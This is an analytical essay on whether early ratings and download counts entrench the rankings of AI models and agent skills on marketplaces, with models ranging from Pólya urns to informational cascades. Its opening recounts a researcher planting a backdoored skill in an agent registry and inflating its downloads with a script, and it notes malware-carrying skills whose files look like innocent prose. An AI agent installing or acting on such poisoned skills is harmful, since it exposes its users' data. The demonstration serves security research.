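# Do early user ratings fix the ranking of AI models and agents, whatever their safety?

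## What the question asks and how AI marketplaces rank what they list

Public listing sites offer AI models and AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Model hubs such as Hugging Face publish models for download. Agent marketplaces list agents or skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent installs to gain an ability. These sites hold far more than anyone could inspect, so they sort their listings, often by earlier users' downloads, likes, votes or scores. Visitors often have little else to help them judge whether a listing is safe.

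In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a skill with a backdoor to ClawdHub (now ClawHub), the skill registry of the AI assistant OpenClaw, and used a script to add about 4,000 false downloads. According to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*, the skill rose to the top of the download chart and developers in seven countries downloaded it. O'Reilly had made the backdoor harmless because it was a demonstration. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* points out that the download count was the site's signal to users that a skill was safe.

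O'Reilly's lead was fake, but the same questions apply to genuine leads. Does a listing that gets ahead early stay ahead, and is its rank at all related to its safety?

### Ratings, counts and leads

A *rating* is a score, vote, like or review that a user gives after using a product. A *popularity count* is a public total, such as downloads, installs or stars. People often mistake popularity counts for ratings, and software can add to the confusion. On ClawHub, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API*, a program that requests skills in order of "rating" gets them in order of stars, which are one-click marks of approval, not scores out of five. Likes have features of both ratings and popularity counts. Each like is one person's judgement, but the total leaves out people who tried the product and disliked it.

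A *ranking* is the order in which a platform shows its listings, which it usually computes from ratings and popularity counts. This can lead to *cumulative advantage*, in which past success raises the chance of further success. People pick from the top of the list, and each pick adds to the count that keeps the listing there. *Path dependence* is a stronger condition, in which the final outcome depends on the order of early events, so the same market run twice can end differently. A market can have cumulative advantage without much path dependence if the best product pulls ahead early in every run and the feedback only widens its lead.

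*Lock-in* is an early lead that later ratings do not undo. It is permanent if later ratings would never undo the lead, and practical if they would undo it only after users have moved to newer products. Suppose skill A starts with 4,000 installs and skill B, which is better, starts with none but gains 50 more installs a week than A. On a chart of all-time installs, B needs 80 weeks to catch up. If new models make both skills obsolete within a year, A leads for their entire useful lives, so the lock-in is practical but not permanent.

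If first place itself brings A another 60 installs a week, B falls 10 installs further behind every week despite being better, and A keeps its lead as long as those conditions hold. Without that boost, a chart that counted only the last seven days would erase A's head start almost at once. With it, the same chart would change nothing, because A also gets more installs than B in each individual week. The length of the counting window therefore matters, but less than how strongly position affects users' choices.

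### What a user can and cannot judge

Ratings can reflect only what raters notice. Economists commonly sort product attributes by when, if ever, a buyer can notice them. Phillip Nelson's *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970) distinguished search attributes, which a buyer can inspect before purchase (the cut of a dress), from experience attributes, which the buyer learns by using the product (the taste of canned tuna). Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence attributes, which remain expensive to judge even after use. The removal of an appendix was their example, because the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the organ was diseased.

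For AI products, speed is roughly a search attribute, since a buyer can look up published measurements or watch a demonstration. Helpfulness is an experience attribute, and hidden data theft is often a credence attribute. For example, a skill might tidy spreadsheets but also send a copy of each file to a stranger's server. The user is pleased with the tidy spreadsheet and leaves a like. If a stolen password causes trouble two months later, the user has no obvious way to trace it to the skill, so the like remains.

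Inspecting a skill beforehand may not help much either. 1Password's *From magic to malware* describes a skill that delivered malware but had a normal-looking listing, with the usual description and overview. O'Reilly told The Stack that even a careful reader of a skill's files can miss the danger, because the files may be innocent-looking prose and the harm depends on how the model interprets it.

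A *hidden safety property* is a safety trait that an ordinary user cannot judge before or after use. Weak resistance to misuse is another example, because someone who never asks for help with a crime never finds out whether the model would have given it. The people whom such help would harm are mostly not customers and leave no reviews.

Many safety failures are visible to users. A user can tell when a chatbot is abusive, and if an agent deletes the wrong folder, users will probably say so in reviews where the marketplace has them. Ratings can therefore contain some safety information. Which failures get noticed also depends on who is looking and what tools they have. A security firm that runs a skill in an isolated machine and records its network traffic can catch data theft that a normal user would miss. If a platform shows the firm's verdict on the listing, what was a credence attribute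 becomes something close to a search attribute, to the extent that the verdict is reliable.

### What the platforms show

Few AI platforms use star ratings. The main exception is OpenAI's GPT Store, a catalogue of customised versions of ChatGPT. It opened with a leaderboard of popular and trending entries (OpenAI, *Introducing the GPT Store*). From February 2024, users could also rate entries, and each entry's page showed its rating and number of conversations (OpenAI, *Release notes*). The public signals on other platforms are mostly counts.

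Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 2,977,069 models in June 2026, with each model's downloads and likes. The "Trending" list had 100 pages of 30 models, so a visitor who clicked through every page would have seen about one model in a thousand. Hugging Face seems not to have published the trending formula, judging by the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*. One page placed a recently updated text-detection model with 16 likes above Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had 4,600, so the formula does not rank models by lifetime likes.

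Hugging Face's download figure counts web requests rather than people. Its *Models Download Stats* explains that the site counts every request for certain files, by default a small configuration file, including requests that fetch only a file's header. Sayed and Schuldt (2025) warn in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* that automated pipelines and repeated pulls can inflate the total. In their 30-day snapshot from September 2025, Facebook's small OPT-125M model had 8.1 million downloads and 218 likes, while Meta's Llama 3 8B had 2.1 million downloads and 6,332 likes. The order of these two models therefore depends on whether a visitor sorts by downloads or likes.

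Skill registries differ a good deal in how much weight they give to past popularity. ClawHub listings include downloads, installs, stars, a security scan and a moderation status, according to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *ClawHub* page said that the registry tracked stars and downloads "to improve ranking and visibility". Under the more specific rules in place as of November 2026, search ranks skills mainly by how well they match the query, with a small bonus for popularity. The bonus is logarithmic, so going from 100 downloads to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, and it stops growing above a cap. Popularity matters more in ClawHub's browsing lists, where "recommended" uses engagement and recency, and "trending" uses installs over the last seven days.

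The other large registry, skills.sh, belongs to the web company Vercel. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the registry ranks skills by anonymous install counts and removes duplicates hourly, which should make O'Reilly's trick harder. Vercel's *API Reference* lists all-time installs as the default view. The 80-week example above uses the same rule, which preserves an early lead longer than any other rule described here.

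Both registries use safety to decide whether a skill is listed, but neither lists safety as a ranking factor. ClawHub can hide or block a skill, but a program that searches the registry has to turn on a filter to be sure of excluding skills that moderators have flagged as suspicious. Vercel excludes a skill that fails every partner's audit. A skill that passes one audit and fails the rest can stay listed, ranked by its installs, with the audit results on its page.

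ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of agents' identities and of feedback about them, went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 feedback records on three blockchains by mid-May. The registry does not rank agents. An early draft of the specification, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, prescribed scores from 0 to 100 and left complicated aggregation to outside services, with a warning about Sybil attacks, in which one party creates many fake reviewers. The later version accepts almost any number under almost any label. A record may contain a trust score or a response time in milliseconds, so Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer*, a site for browsing the registry, averages only the feedback under labels that it has approved. An agent's standing therefore depends partly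 on which explorer the customer uses.

Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, comes closest to separating votes from popularity. A user types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the user votes for one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count, so voters cannot simply follow the leaderboard. The site turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength *s* and sets the chance that model A beats model B at *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)). The score is the strength that best fits the results. Appearing in more contests makes a model's score more precise but does not in itself raise it, whereas a download count rises with exposure. The leaderboard may still influence which models people choose to use elsewhere, but those choices do not feed back into the votes.

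ChatGPT's app directory lists outside services that work inside the chatbot, and OpenAI's staff have a large say in what users see there. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) says that apps must pass a review, and that those which "resonate with users" may later get a more prominent place. In a developer forum thread, *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff calls the listings "fairly manual". Developers there complain that the category pages never change and show only big brands, and one developer's list of requests starts with user ratings. If they are right that the pages never change, apps can keep an early lead even without user ratings.

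| Kind of platform | What users see | What sets the order | Does the order steer the next user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub: Hugging Face | Downloads, likes | "Trending", by an apparently unpublished formula; other sorts on request | Yes |
| Skill registry: ClawHub | Downloads, installs, stars, scan status | In search, relevance plus a capped popularity bonus | Somewhat in search, more in browsing lists |
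| Skill registry: skills.sh | Installs, audit results | All-time installs by default | Yes |
| On-chain agent registry: ERC-8004 | Feedback values with labels | Outside explorers, each by its own rule | Depends on the explorer |
| Voting leaderboard: Arena | Scores from blind votes | Strength estimated from wins and losses | Not in the contests that count; possibly elsewhere |
| Assistant app store: ChatGPT apps | Featured apps, categories | Largely staff choice; popularity may count | Yes, mainly through staff choice |

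### Three claims, and what would test them

The worry that early ratings fix the ranking whatever the safety of the products bundles together three claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that early ratings have lasting effects. A good product would attract users both in its first month and a year later, so early popularity may not be the cause of later popularity. The best test gives some listings an early boost at random and follows them. If the boosted listings are still ahead long afterwards, that supports the claim. A closing gap weakens it, though a lead that fades in six months still lasts long enough for practical lock-in if the product is obsolete in five.

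The claim that these effects override quality goes further. Testing it requires a measure of quality that the crowd has not influenced, such as the judgement of people who cannot see the counts, and preferably several runs of the same market. The claim is supported if poor products sometimes finish on top and good ones sometimes finish low. It is weakened if the same good products win every time and early luck only reorders products of about equal quality. A mixed result is quite possible, with luck deciding the middle of the list and quality deciding the top and bottom.

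Testing the claim that ranking is unrelated to safety requires safety measurements from outside the rating system, such as code audits or attack tests, on listings from the whole range of the ranking. Finding that unsafe listings are as common near the top as near the bottom would support the claim. Finding that popular listings tend to be either safer or more dangerous would count against it. The result may well differ between failures that users notice and hidden safety properties, so a single figure for "safety" can mislead. A sample taken after the platform has removed its worst listings can also mislead. Even if popular listings were safer, that would not prove that ratings detect safety, since well-funded publishers may simply be better at both marketing and security.

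None of the three settles the others. A registry's users could agree within a month on the most useful skill, without luck playing any part, and its ranking could still not reflect the risk of data theft. An early lead could last for years in a registry that admitted only skills that had passed a thorough audit, and the main harm would be that people used a slightly worse spreadsheet tool.

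## Mathematical models in which early success fixes later shares

Whether an early lead can last depends partly on arithmetic, and the standard model is the Pólya urn, which Pólya and Eggenberger described in 1923. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats the process. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In the market version, each colour is a product and each ball is a past sale, so every new customer buys what a randomly chosen earlier customer bought.

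The share of red balls always settles down (Arthur, Ermoliev and Kaniovski, 1987, *Non-Linear Urn Processes*), but at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The first added ball moves the share by 17 percentage points and the thousandth by at most 0.1 points, so nearly all the random variation comes from the early draws. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, the outcome is much more predictable, with a final share of red between 43% and 57% in about 95% of runs.

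Early luck lasts in Pólya's urn because the share of red balls doesn't tend to return to any particular value. If the share is x and the chance of adding a red ball is q(x), the nth ball changes the share by (q(x) − x)/n on average. In Pólya's urn q(x) = x, so the average change is zero. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) reviews a more general urn, which several groups invented independently in the early 1980s and in which q can be almost any function. In this urn, the share drifts towards values where q(x) = x and small deviations tend to shrink. If there is only one such value, every run ends there. If there are several, early luck determines which one a run ends at.

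### How strong the feedback is

In a version often used for markets, each product has a *fitness* f, which is its appeal to customers apart from its popularity, and a number of past sales X. The chance that product i makes the next sale is

f(i)·X(i)^γ / Σ f(j)·X(j)^γ

where the sum runs over all products and γ is the feedback strength. Suppose A has 200 sales, B has 100, and they are equally fit. A's chance of making the next sale is 50% if γ is 0, 59% if γ is 0.5, 67% if γ is 1 and 80% if γ is 2.

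Fitness covers only what customers can perceive, so a hidden safety property has no effect on f. These models can therefore predict that "the fitter product wins" without predicting whether the safer product does.

The long-run results below come from *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) and *On the Duration and Intensity of Competitions in Nonlinear Pólya Urn Processes* (Jiang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016).

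| Feedback strength | Equally fit products | One product fitter |
|---|---|---|
| γ below 1 | Shares become equal | Shares settle at fixed values that favour the fitter product |
| γ equal to 1 | Shares settle at random values | The fitter product's share approaches 100% |
| γ above 1 | One product makes all but a finite number of sales; early luck decides which | The same, and the less fit product can be the winner |

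When γ is below 1, early luck has no effect on the final shares. If one product is k times as fit as its only rival, its sales end up k^(1/(1−γ)) times as large, whatever the starting counts. In the long run, cumulative advantage therefore magnifies differences in fitness. A 5% advantage in fitness becomes a 10% advantage in sales when γ is 0.5, and 63% when γ is 0.9.

If the two products are equally fit and γ is between 0.5 and 1, both shares approach 50%, but one product eventually takes first place and never loses it. A chart that showed only the order would therefore stop changing, and it would suggest a difference in quality that didn't exist. With γ at 0.5 or below, the two products keep exchanging first place forever.

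#### Equal to 1: the better product wins, eventually

When γ is exactly 1, the fitter product is certain to win eventually, but it may take an extremely long time. Jiang and colleagues use a method called exponential embedding, which can be used to calculate how long. It treats each product's sales as growing independently in continuous time, with every existing sale producing new sales at a rate equal to the product's fitness. Each product's sales then grow exponentially. If A has fitness 1.05 and B has fitness 1, A's sales grow roughly as e^(1.05s) and B's as e^s, where s is time, so the ratio of B's sales to A's falls as e^(−0.05s). Because A eventually makes up nearly the whole market, the total number of sales, t, also grows roughly as e^(1.05s), and the ratio therefore falls roughly as t^(−0.048).

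For this ratio to halve, A's sales must grow by a factor of 2^21, or about 2.1 million. Two products that start at 1,000 sales each would reach a two-to-one split only when the better one had sold about two billion copies. The required growth falls quickly as the fitness gap widens, to 2,048-fold for a 10% advantage, 64-fold for 20%, eightfold for 50%, and fourfold if one product is twice as fit as the other.

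O'Reilly's backdoored skill had about 4,000 false downloads. If γ were 1 and users treated those downloads as real, a rival with 2,000 downloads and a 5% advantage in fitness would typically catch up when each skill had about 4.2 billion downloads. The lead would eventually end, but no skill will be in use long enough for that to matter. A rival twice as fit would catch up at 8,000 downloads each. So when γ is 1, the size of the quality gap mostly determines whether an early lead outweighs quality in practice.

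#### Above 1: the worse product can win for good

With γ above 1, the leader's advantage grows faster than its sales do, and from some point on it makes every sale. This can happen almost at once. If γ = 2 and two equally fit products start with one sale each, whichever makes the next sale has a 54% chance of making every sale after that, a figure found by multiplying the probabilities of each sale in the run. If one product is half as fit as the other, it still has a 10% chance of making every sale from the start. Its total chance of winning is higher, since it can also lose a few sales and still win.

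Once a market is large, luck matters much less and the outcome depends on who is ahead. Gottfried and Grosskinsky give a formula for two equally fit products, under which a product that leads by 1,026 sales to 974 has about a 98% chance of ending up with the whole market when γ = 2. If one product is k times less fit than the other, it wins when its lead in sales is clearly larger than a tipping point of k^(1/(γ−1)) to one. With γ = 2, a product that is 5% worse needs a lead of only 5%. With γ = 1.1 it needs 63%, and a product half as fit would need about a thousand times its competitor's sales. Quality therefore still matters when γ is above 1, and if γ is only slightly above 1, a large difference in fitness will usually outweigh any ordinary head start.

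Jiang and colleagues also found that when γ is above 1, contests can last much longer between unequal products than between equal ones. They measure a contest's duration by the last moment at which the two products are tied. The chance that this tie comes after t sales falls as t^(0.5−γ) for equally fit products but only as t^(1−γ) for unequal ones. For unequal products with γ = 1.2, t must be 100,000 times larger for that chance to fall to a tenth. The better product can therefore overturn the worse one's early lead very late, though this becomes less likely as sales accumulate.

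The results so far all depend on γ, which nobody can read off a download chart. Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that feedback functions are usually hypothetical and can "barely be measured in real systems". Experiments that run several copies of the same market, such as Music Lab, come closer to revealing γ.

### Copying, ranked lists and caps

Early sales can strongly influence later ones even when customers have only a weak urge to conform. Suppose each customer asks three earlier customers and buys whatever most of them bought. A product with 60% of past sales will be the majority choice in 65% of these samples, so its share tends to rise. *Large Deviations Theory of Increasing Returns* (2022) notes that in markets of this kind one of two companies almost surely reaches a monopoly. It also analyses a variant in which some customers, the contrarians, buy the opposite of what their sample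 suggests. For samples of three, we can calculate that the market returns to an even split if more than one customer in six is a contrarian. If one in ten is, the market settles at about 85 to 15, and early luck determines which product gets the larger share. A moderate amount of independent judgement can therefore prevent monopoly without removing path dependence.

Feedback is sharper in a ranked list, where moving from second place to first can change a listing's traffic abruptly, even if the move took a single download. Arthur and colleagues extended their convergence results to urns in which q(x) has jumps like this. Suppose a registry lists two skills by all-time installs, and the better skill gets 80% of new installs when it is first and 40% when it is second. Either order can then persist. If the better skill stays on top, its share approaches 80%, and if the worse skill stays on top,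 its share approaches 60%. If the better skill is ten installs behind, it has less than a 2% chance of ever drawing level, since each install of deficit multiplies its chance by 2/3. If it instead gets 55% of new installs even from second place, it is certain to catch up from any deficit. With two listings, the outcome depends on whether the better one can attract more than half of new users while the other is displayed above it.

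Some platforms limit the weight they give popularity, as ClawHub does in search with its capped logarithmic bonus. In the urn formula, a cap of 1,000 would treat every count above 1,000 as 1,000. Once both products pass the cap, their past sales cancel out and only fitness matters. The early lead then fades, but the better product no longer takes the whole market. With a 5% advantage in fitness, it gets a 51% share. A logarithm without a cap also lets an early lead fade in the long run, because it grows more slowly than any power of sales.

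However, ClawHub's formula sets a listing's score, while users respond to the listing's position. If the cap leaves two skills with nearly equal scores, a small difference still decides which one appears first and gets the jump in traffic. Capping scores and shuffling the order of nearly tied skills would weaken the feedback more than capping alone.

### Arthur's competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied the same mathematics to products that actually improve as more people adopt them. He set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). According to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, four journals rejected the paper over six years before it appeared as Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

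In the model, buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, each chooses once, and every adoption of a technology raises its value to later buyers. At first everybody follows their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. If B gets far enough ahead, its added value outweighs the first group's preference for A, and everyone buys B from then on. The same applies if A gets far enough ahead. If each group switches when its favourite is ten adoptions behind, one technology takes all later buyers after an average of 100 purchases, and it is equally likely to be A or B.

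Arthur's buyers know exactly what each technology is worth to them when they choose, so none of them makes a mistake. The "small events" that decide the outcome are the order in which buyers happen to arrive. If adoption lowers a technology's value instead of raising it, for example by making its inputs scarce, buyers move towards whichever technology is behind, and the market splits evenly in every run.

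Arthur's simplest case shows lock-in without path dependence. Suppose all buyers have the same tastes. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth 8 and would gain 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer chooses A too. After 20 adoptions A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 68 if everyone had chosen it. The market locks into the worse technology whatever order the buyers arrive in, so a platform that saw the same product win in every run could not conclude that it was the best.

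Arthur's historical examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard and the petrol car, are harder to assess because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. An essay on FindLaw fairly objects that "lock-in" is an interesting claim only if a better alternative was available, and that one product's dominance does not prove this.

AI products probably have both Arthur's kind of feedback, in which adoption makes a product more useful, and the ranked-list kind, in which it only makes the product more visible. A popular open model may attract tutorials, bug fixes and compatible tools, so choosing it because others did can be sensible. A spreadsheet-tidying skill with 4,000 installs is displayed higher because of them but works no better. A registry could undo a lead based on visibility by changing its sort order, but users would still have reason to prefer the model with better tools. Arthur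 warns that once adoption has tipped toward one technology, small subsidies to the loser do nothing and large ones can drive out the winner. A modest promotion for a safer but unpopular model could be just as ineffective. He also notes that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of adoption level off.

### A model with ratings and prices

None of these models contains ratings as such. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2021) add them in *Reputation and Pricing Dynamics in Online Markets*, where a seller's reputation is its rating ω times its past sales X, divided by the total for all sellers:

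r(s) = ω(s)·X(s) / Σ ω(i)·X(i)

A seller's reputation therefore depends partly on its competitor's rating and sales. In one example, a seller with a rating of 4.5 and 100 sales has a reputation of 0.91 when its competitor has a rating of 4.2 and 10 sales. Against a competitor with a rating of 4.9 and 1,000 sales, the same seller's reputation is 0.08.

A buyer who purchases x units at price p from a seller with reputation r gets a payoff of ρ·log(1 + r·x) − p·x, where ρ measures how much buyers value the product. Buyers therefore choose the seller with the highest ratio of reputation to price. All sellers have the same cost c per unit. If they can serve any number of buyers, the seller with the highest reputation, r₁, can charge slightly less than c·r₁/r₂, where r₂ is the second-highest reputation. It then gets every buyer, because competitors cannot match its ratio without selling below cost.

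If the gap in reputation is large enough, the leader need not worry about competitors at all and can charge its ideal monopoly price, √(cρr₁). This requires

r₁ > ρ·r₂²/c

Once that condition holds, it holds forever, because the leader makes all the sales, which raises its reputation and lowers everyone else's until its reputation reaches 1 and the others' reach 0. If the gap is smaller, several sellers may do better by keeping prices high and sharing the buyers, with the threat of a price war to deter undercutting. Sellers with very low reputations still get no buyers.

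#### The six sellers

Ma and colleagues illustrate this with booking counts from six Airbnb houses in Osaka and two sets of ratings, which differ only for seller 1. They also run the first set with the starting sales reversed. The reputations follow directly from the formula:

| Seller | Sales | Rating, set 1 | Reputation | Rating, set 2 | Reputation | Reversed sales | Reputation, set 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
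| 1 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.093 | 0.45 | 0.316 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.248 | 0.80 | 0.187 | 21 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 29 | 0.95 | 0.427 | 0.95 | 0.322 | 7 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.20 | 0.022 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 29 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.60 | 0.196 | 0.60 | 0.147 | 20 | 0.202 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.014 | 0.30 | 0.011 | 60 | 0.302 |

With the paper's values of ρ = 10 and c = 0.1, the monopoly condition is r₁ > 100·r₂². None of the three markets meets it at the start. In the first, the right-hand side is 6.2, but r₁ is a reputation and cannot exceed 1. Seller 3 still ends up with a monopoly in all three. With the first set of ratings, it gains more by undercutting everyone than by sharing the market, and it would meet the condition once total sales reached about 150, which takes less than a day at the model's rate of trade. With the second set, four sellers share the market for three days before seller 3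 takes over.

Ma and colleagues conclude from these runs that initial ratings play "the critical role" in the final state, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. They hold each seller's rating fixed throughout, on the grounds that ratings change much more slowly than sales. The initial rating is therefore also the final rating, and later buyers cannot correct a misleading one. Seller 3 has a rating of 0.95 in every run and wins every run, so changing the other sellers' ratings did not change the winner.

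In the reversed run, seller 3 still wins, although it starts in fourth place and seller 6, with a rating of only 0.30, starts first. The equations suggest why. While sellers share the market, those with lower reputations charge less, so their customers buy more. An average buyer takes about 40 units from seller 3 and 15 from seller 6. After one average day, seller 3's sales multiplied by its rating come to about 83, and the next-best seller's to 42, so a day's trade more than offsets seller 6's head start. Sharing the market also mattered, because if the sellers had competed on price from the first day, seller 6 would have taken every buyer and kept them.

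The published runs therefore show that a permanent gap in ratings can outweigh a small head start, but not that early ratings or early luck decide the outcome. Testing the effect of luck would require rerunning the market with the same ratings and starting sales but different random arrivals. Luck could matter in the second market, where the same arithmetic puts seller 2 slightly ahead of seller 3 after an average first day.

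A larger head start gives the opposite result. If seller 1 starts the first market with 4,000 sales instead of 60, about as many as O'Reilly's false downloads, and keeps its rating of 0.10, the lowest of the six, its reputation becomes 0.87. The next-highest is 0.06, so the monopoly condition holds from the first day. Buyers pay seller 1 about 93 cents a unit at first, and the price rises towards a dollar as its reputation approaches 1, even though seller 3, with a rating of 0.95, offers the product for 10 cents. A head start of about 2,500 sales would have been enough. This happens because the model multiplies ratings by sales, so enough sales can make up for any rating above zero. A site that sorted by average rating alone would avoid this problem but have others, such as newcomers reaching the top with a single perfect score.

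#### Limited capacity

If each seller can serve only one buyer per day, no monopoly forms, because once the most reputable seller is full, the next buyer has to go to the second most reputable, and so on. In the simulation, an average of ten buyers arrive each day and there are six sellers, so even the least reputable seller gets a customer on about 93% of days. With an average of three buyers a day, that would drop to about 8%. All six sellers survive, and their reputations end up in the same order as their ratings. Ma and colleagues found the same order when each seller could serve several buyers, up to a limit.

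Downloadable model weights and skills fit the unlimited case, because one more copy costs almost nothing and nobody has to wait. Most weights are free, however, so they fit the mathematical model's treatment of prices less well. The monopoly condition gets harder to meet as c approaches zero, but it only determines when the leader can ignore competitors in setting its price. If every product is free, buyers in the mathematical model choose the one with the highest reputation, so any lead wins the whole market. Real hubs are less extreme because users want different things, whereas all buyers in the mathematical model have identical tastes. Someone who needs an AI model small enough for a laptop will not download a huge one just because it is popular.

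Hosted agents are closer to the limited case, at least in the short run. They run on the provider's computers, each task costs money, and a sudden rush can cause queues or usage limits that send customers elsewhere. But a successful provider can usually rent more computers, so the limit may protect competitors for weeks rather than years. An agent whose work needs human review is harder to scale and would leave more customers for competitors. Even then, the customers that the leader turns away go to the agent with the next-best ratio of reputation to price, which may not be safer.

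## Models of buyers who learn from ratings, and what they cannot learn

The ratings in the models below, unlike the fixed ratings in Ma and colleagues' model, change as buyers report their experiences, and later buyers take these reports into account. The reports can undo an undeserved lead, but only if somebody keeps trying the product that is behind and notices what is good or bad about it.

### Published choices and published outcomes

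*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Abhijit Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, 1992) explain how sensible people can all copy the same mistake. In the simplest version, one of two products is better, and each buyer has a private hint that is right two times in three. Buyers choose in turn, seeing earlier choices but not the hints behind them. A buyer whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own hint.

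The first buyer has only her hint to go on. If the second makes the same choice, the third should copy them even if his own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth buyer therefore learns nothing new from his choice, so she should copy too, and so should everyone after her. This is an *informational cascade*. With these numbers, the crowd settles on the worse product in one run out of five, and the thousandth buyer knows no more than the third did. The cascade is fragile, though, because one public hint of the same quality against the crowd's choice would make the next buyer's own hint matter again.

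Ratings record how well a product worked for its users, while download counts record only that they chose it. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Learning from Reviews* that reviews escape this kind of herding because reviewers describe their own experience, which does not depend on what they believed when they bought. If a thousand people install a poor spreadsheet tool because others did, the install count makes the tool look better, but honest reviews make it look worse. A registry that shows only installs lacks that correction. The argument assumes that the existing score doesn't influence reviewers' judgement.

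### When reviews reveal quality

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a buyer's satisfaction with a product is

u = θ + ζ + Q − p

where Q is 1 if the product is good and 0 if it is bad, p is the price, θ is the part of the buyer's taste that she knows in advance, and ζ is the part that she discovers afterwards. She buys if θ + E[ζ] + q − p is at least zero, where E[ζ] is the average of ζ and q is the probability, judging by the reviews, that the product is good.

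They prove that buyers who can see the full history of reviews eventually learn the truth if the keenest possible buyer would still buy a product that she believed to be bad. Otherwise, unlucky reviews can push q so low that nobody buys, so reviews stop and q stays where it is. Free products meet the condition more easily because p is zero, although installing one still takes time. But the model has only one product, so the keenest buyer's alternative is to go without. Someone who can switch to a well-reviewed competitor is less likely to buy a product that she believes to be bad.

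Reviews also depend on who chooses to buy, so a product's share of likes can rise as its reputation falls. Suppose a bad product is free, tastes θ are spread evenly between −1 and 1, there are no later surprises, and people leave a like if θ is at least zero. If everyone believes the product is good, everyone tries it and half of the reviews are likes. If everyone believes it is bad, only people with θ of at least zero try it, so every review is a like.

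Buyers who see every review in order can correct for this, at least if they are as good at statistics as the buyers in the model. Buyers who see only a summary, such as the share of likes, are sure to learn whether a product is good if good products always get a clearly higher share than bad ones, whatever people believed when they bought. Acemoglu and colleagues give an example without that gap, in which even 1,000 reviews can leave buyers unable to tell good from bad. Reporting likes as a share of all potential customers, including those who decided not to buy, solves the problem in that example. A model hub could approximate this by showing likes per page view.

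### Twenty-five transactions on eBay

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimate how quickly buyers learn this way. For a year, they followed eBay sellers who had posted their first listing in March 2011. They also surveyed American online shoppers about how often good and bad sellers provide a good experience. In their model, a buyer is more likely to leave a rating if the transaction changed her opinion of the seller or if the experience was good, so unhappy buyers are underrepresented in the ratings.

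Hui and colleagues tested the model in two ways. First, they found that, as predicted, buyers rated sellers' early transactions more often than later ones, when there was less left to learn. Second, they looked at negative ratings that buyers had left by mistake and that later disappeared from the record. As the model predicts, these made the next buyers more likely to leave a rating, and more likely to leave a negative one.

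In simulations with the fitted model, the chance of correctly classifying a seller as high or low quality is above 95% after 25 transactions, which produce about 17 ratings. Always guessing "high" would be right about 70% of the time, because the surveyed shoppers gave a new eBay seller a 70% chance of being high quality, according to Hui and colleagues' earlier version (2023). The model also has only two kinds of seller, neither of which ever changes. Still, 17 biased ratings remove most of the uncertainty, which is strong evidence that a misleading early rating need not mislead buyers forever.

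### Products that never get 25 transactions

However, a product has to keep attracting customers while they learn about it. Suppose that good newcomers satisfy 90% of customers and bad ones 50%, that buyers start out 70% sure that a newcomer is good, and that an established competitor satisfies a steady 75%. Buyers expect the newcomer to satisfy 78%, so they try it. If the first customer is unhappy, the estimate falls to 63% and everyone goes to the competitor from then on. A good newcomer needs three satisfied customers before its first unhappy one to keep attracting buyers after that complaint. About three times in ten, a good newcomer loses its customers permanently, even though it is better than the competitor and every buyer reports honestly.

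Here nobody ever produces the missing information, whereas in a cascade it exists but stays private. Computer scientists call this the failure of the "greedy" strategy in a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which someone must repeatedly choose between options of unknown value. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) describes the classic example. Two products have one rating each, and the better one happened to fail while the worse one happened to work. Buyers who go by the average choose the worse one. Its one success keeps its average above the better one's zero, so nobody tries the better one again.

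More early ratings make the trap less likely but do not remove it. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that the failure can still have a substantial probability even when each option starts with many ratings. Pessimistic buyers do no better than neutral ones. A small fraction of optimists, who give products with few ratings the benefit of the doubt, helps a great deal. The 2026 paper shows that the trap also remains when each user tries several times, for example by generating a few images with different AI tools and keeping the best. This holds for any fixed number of tries, provided that each try has some small cost.

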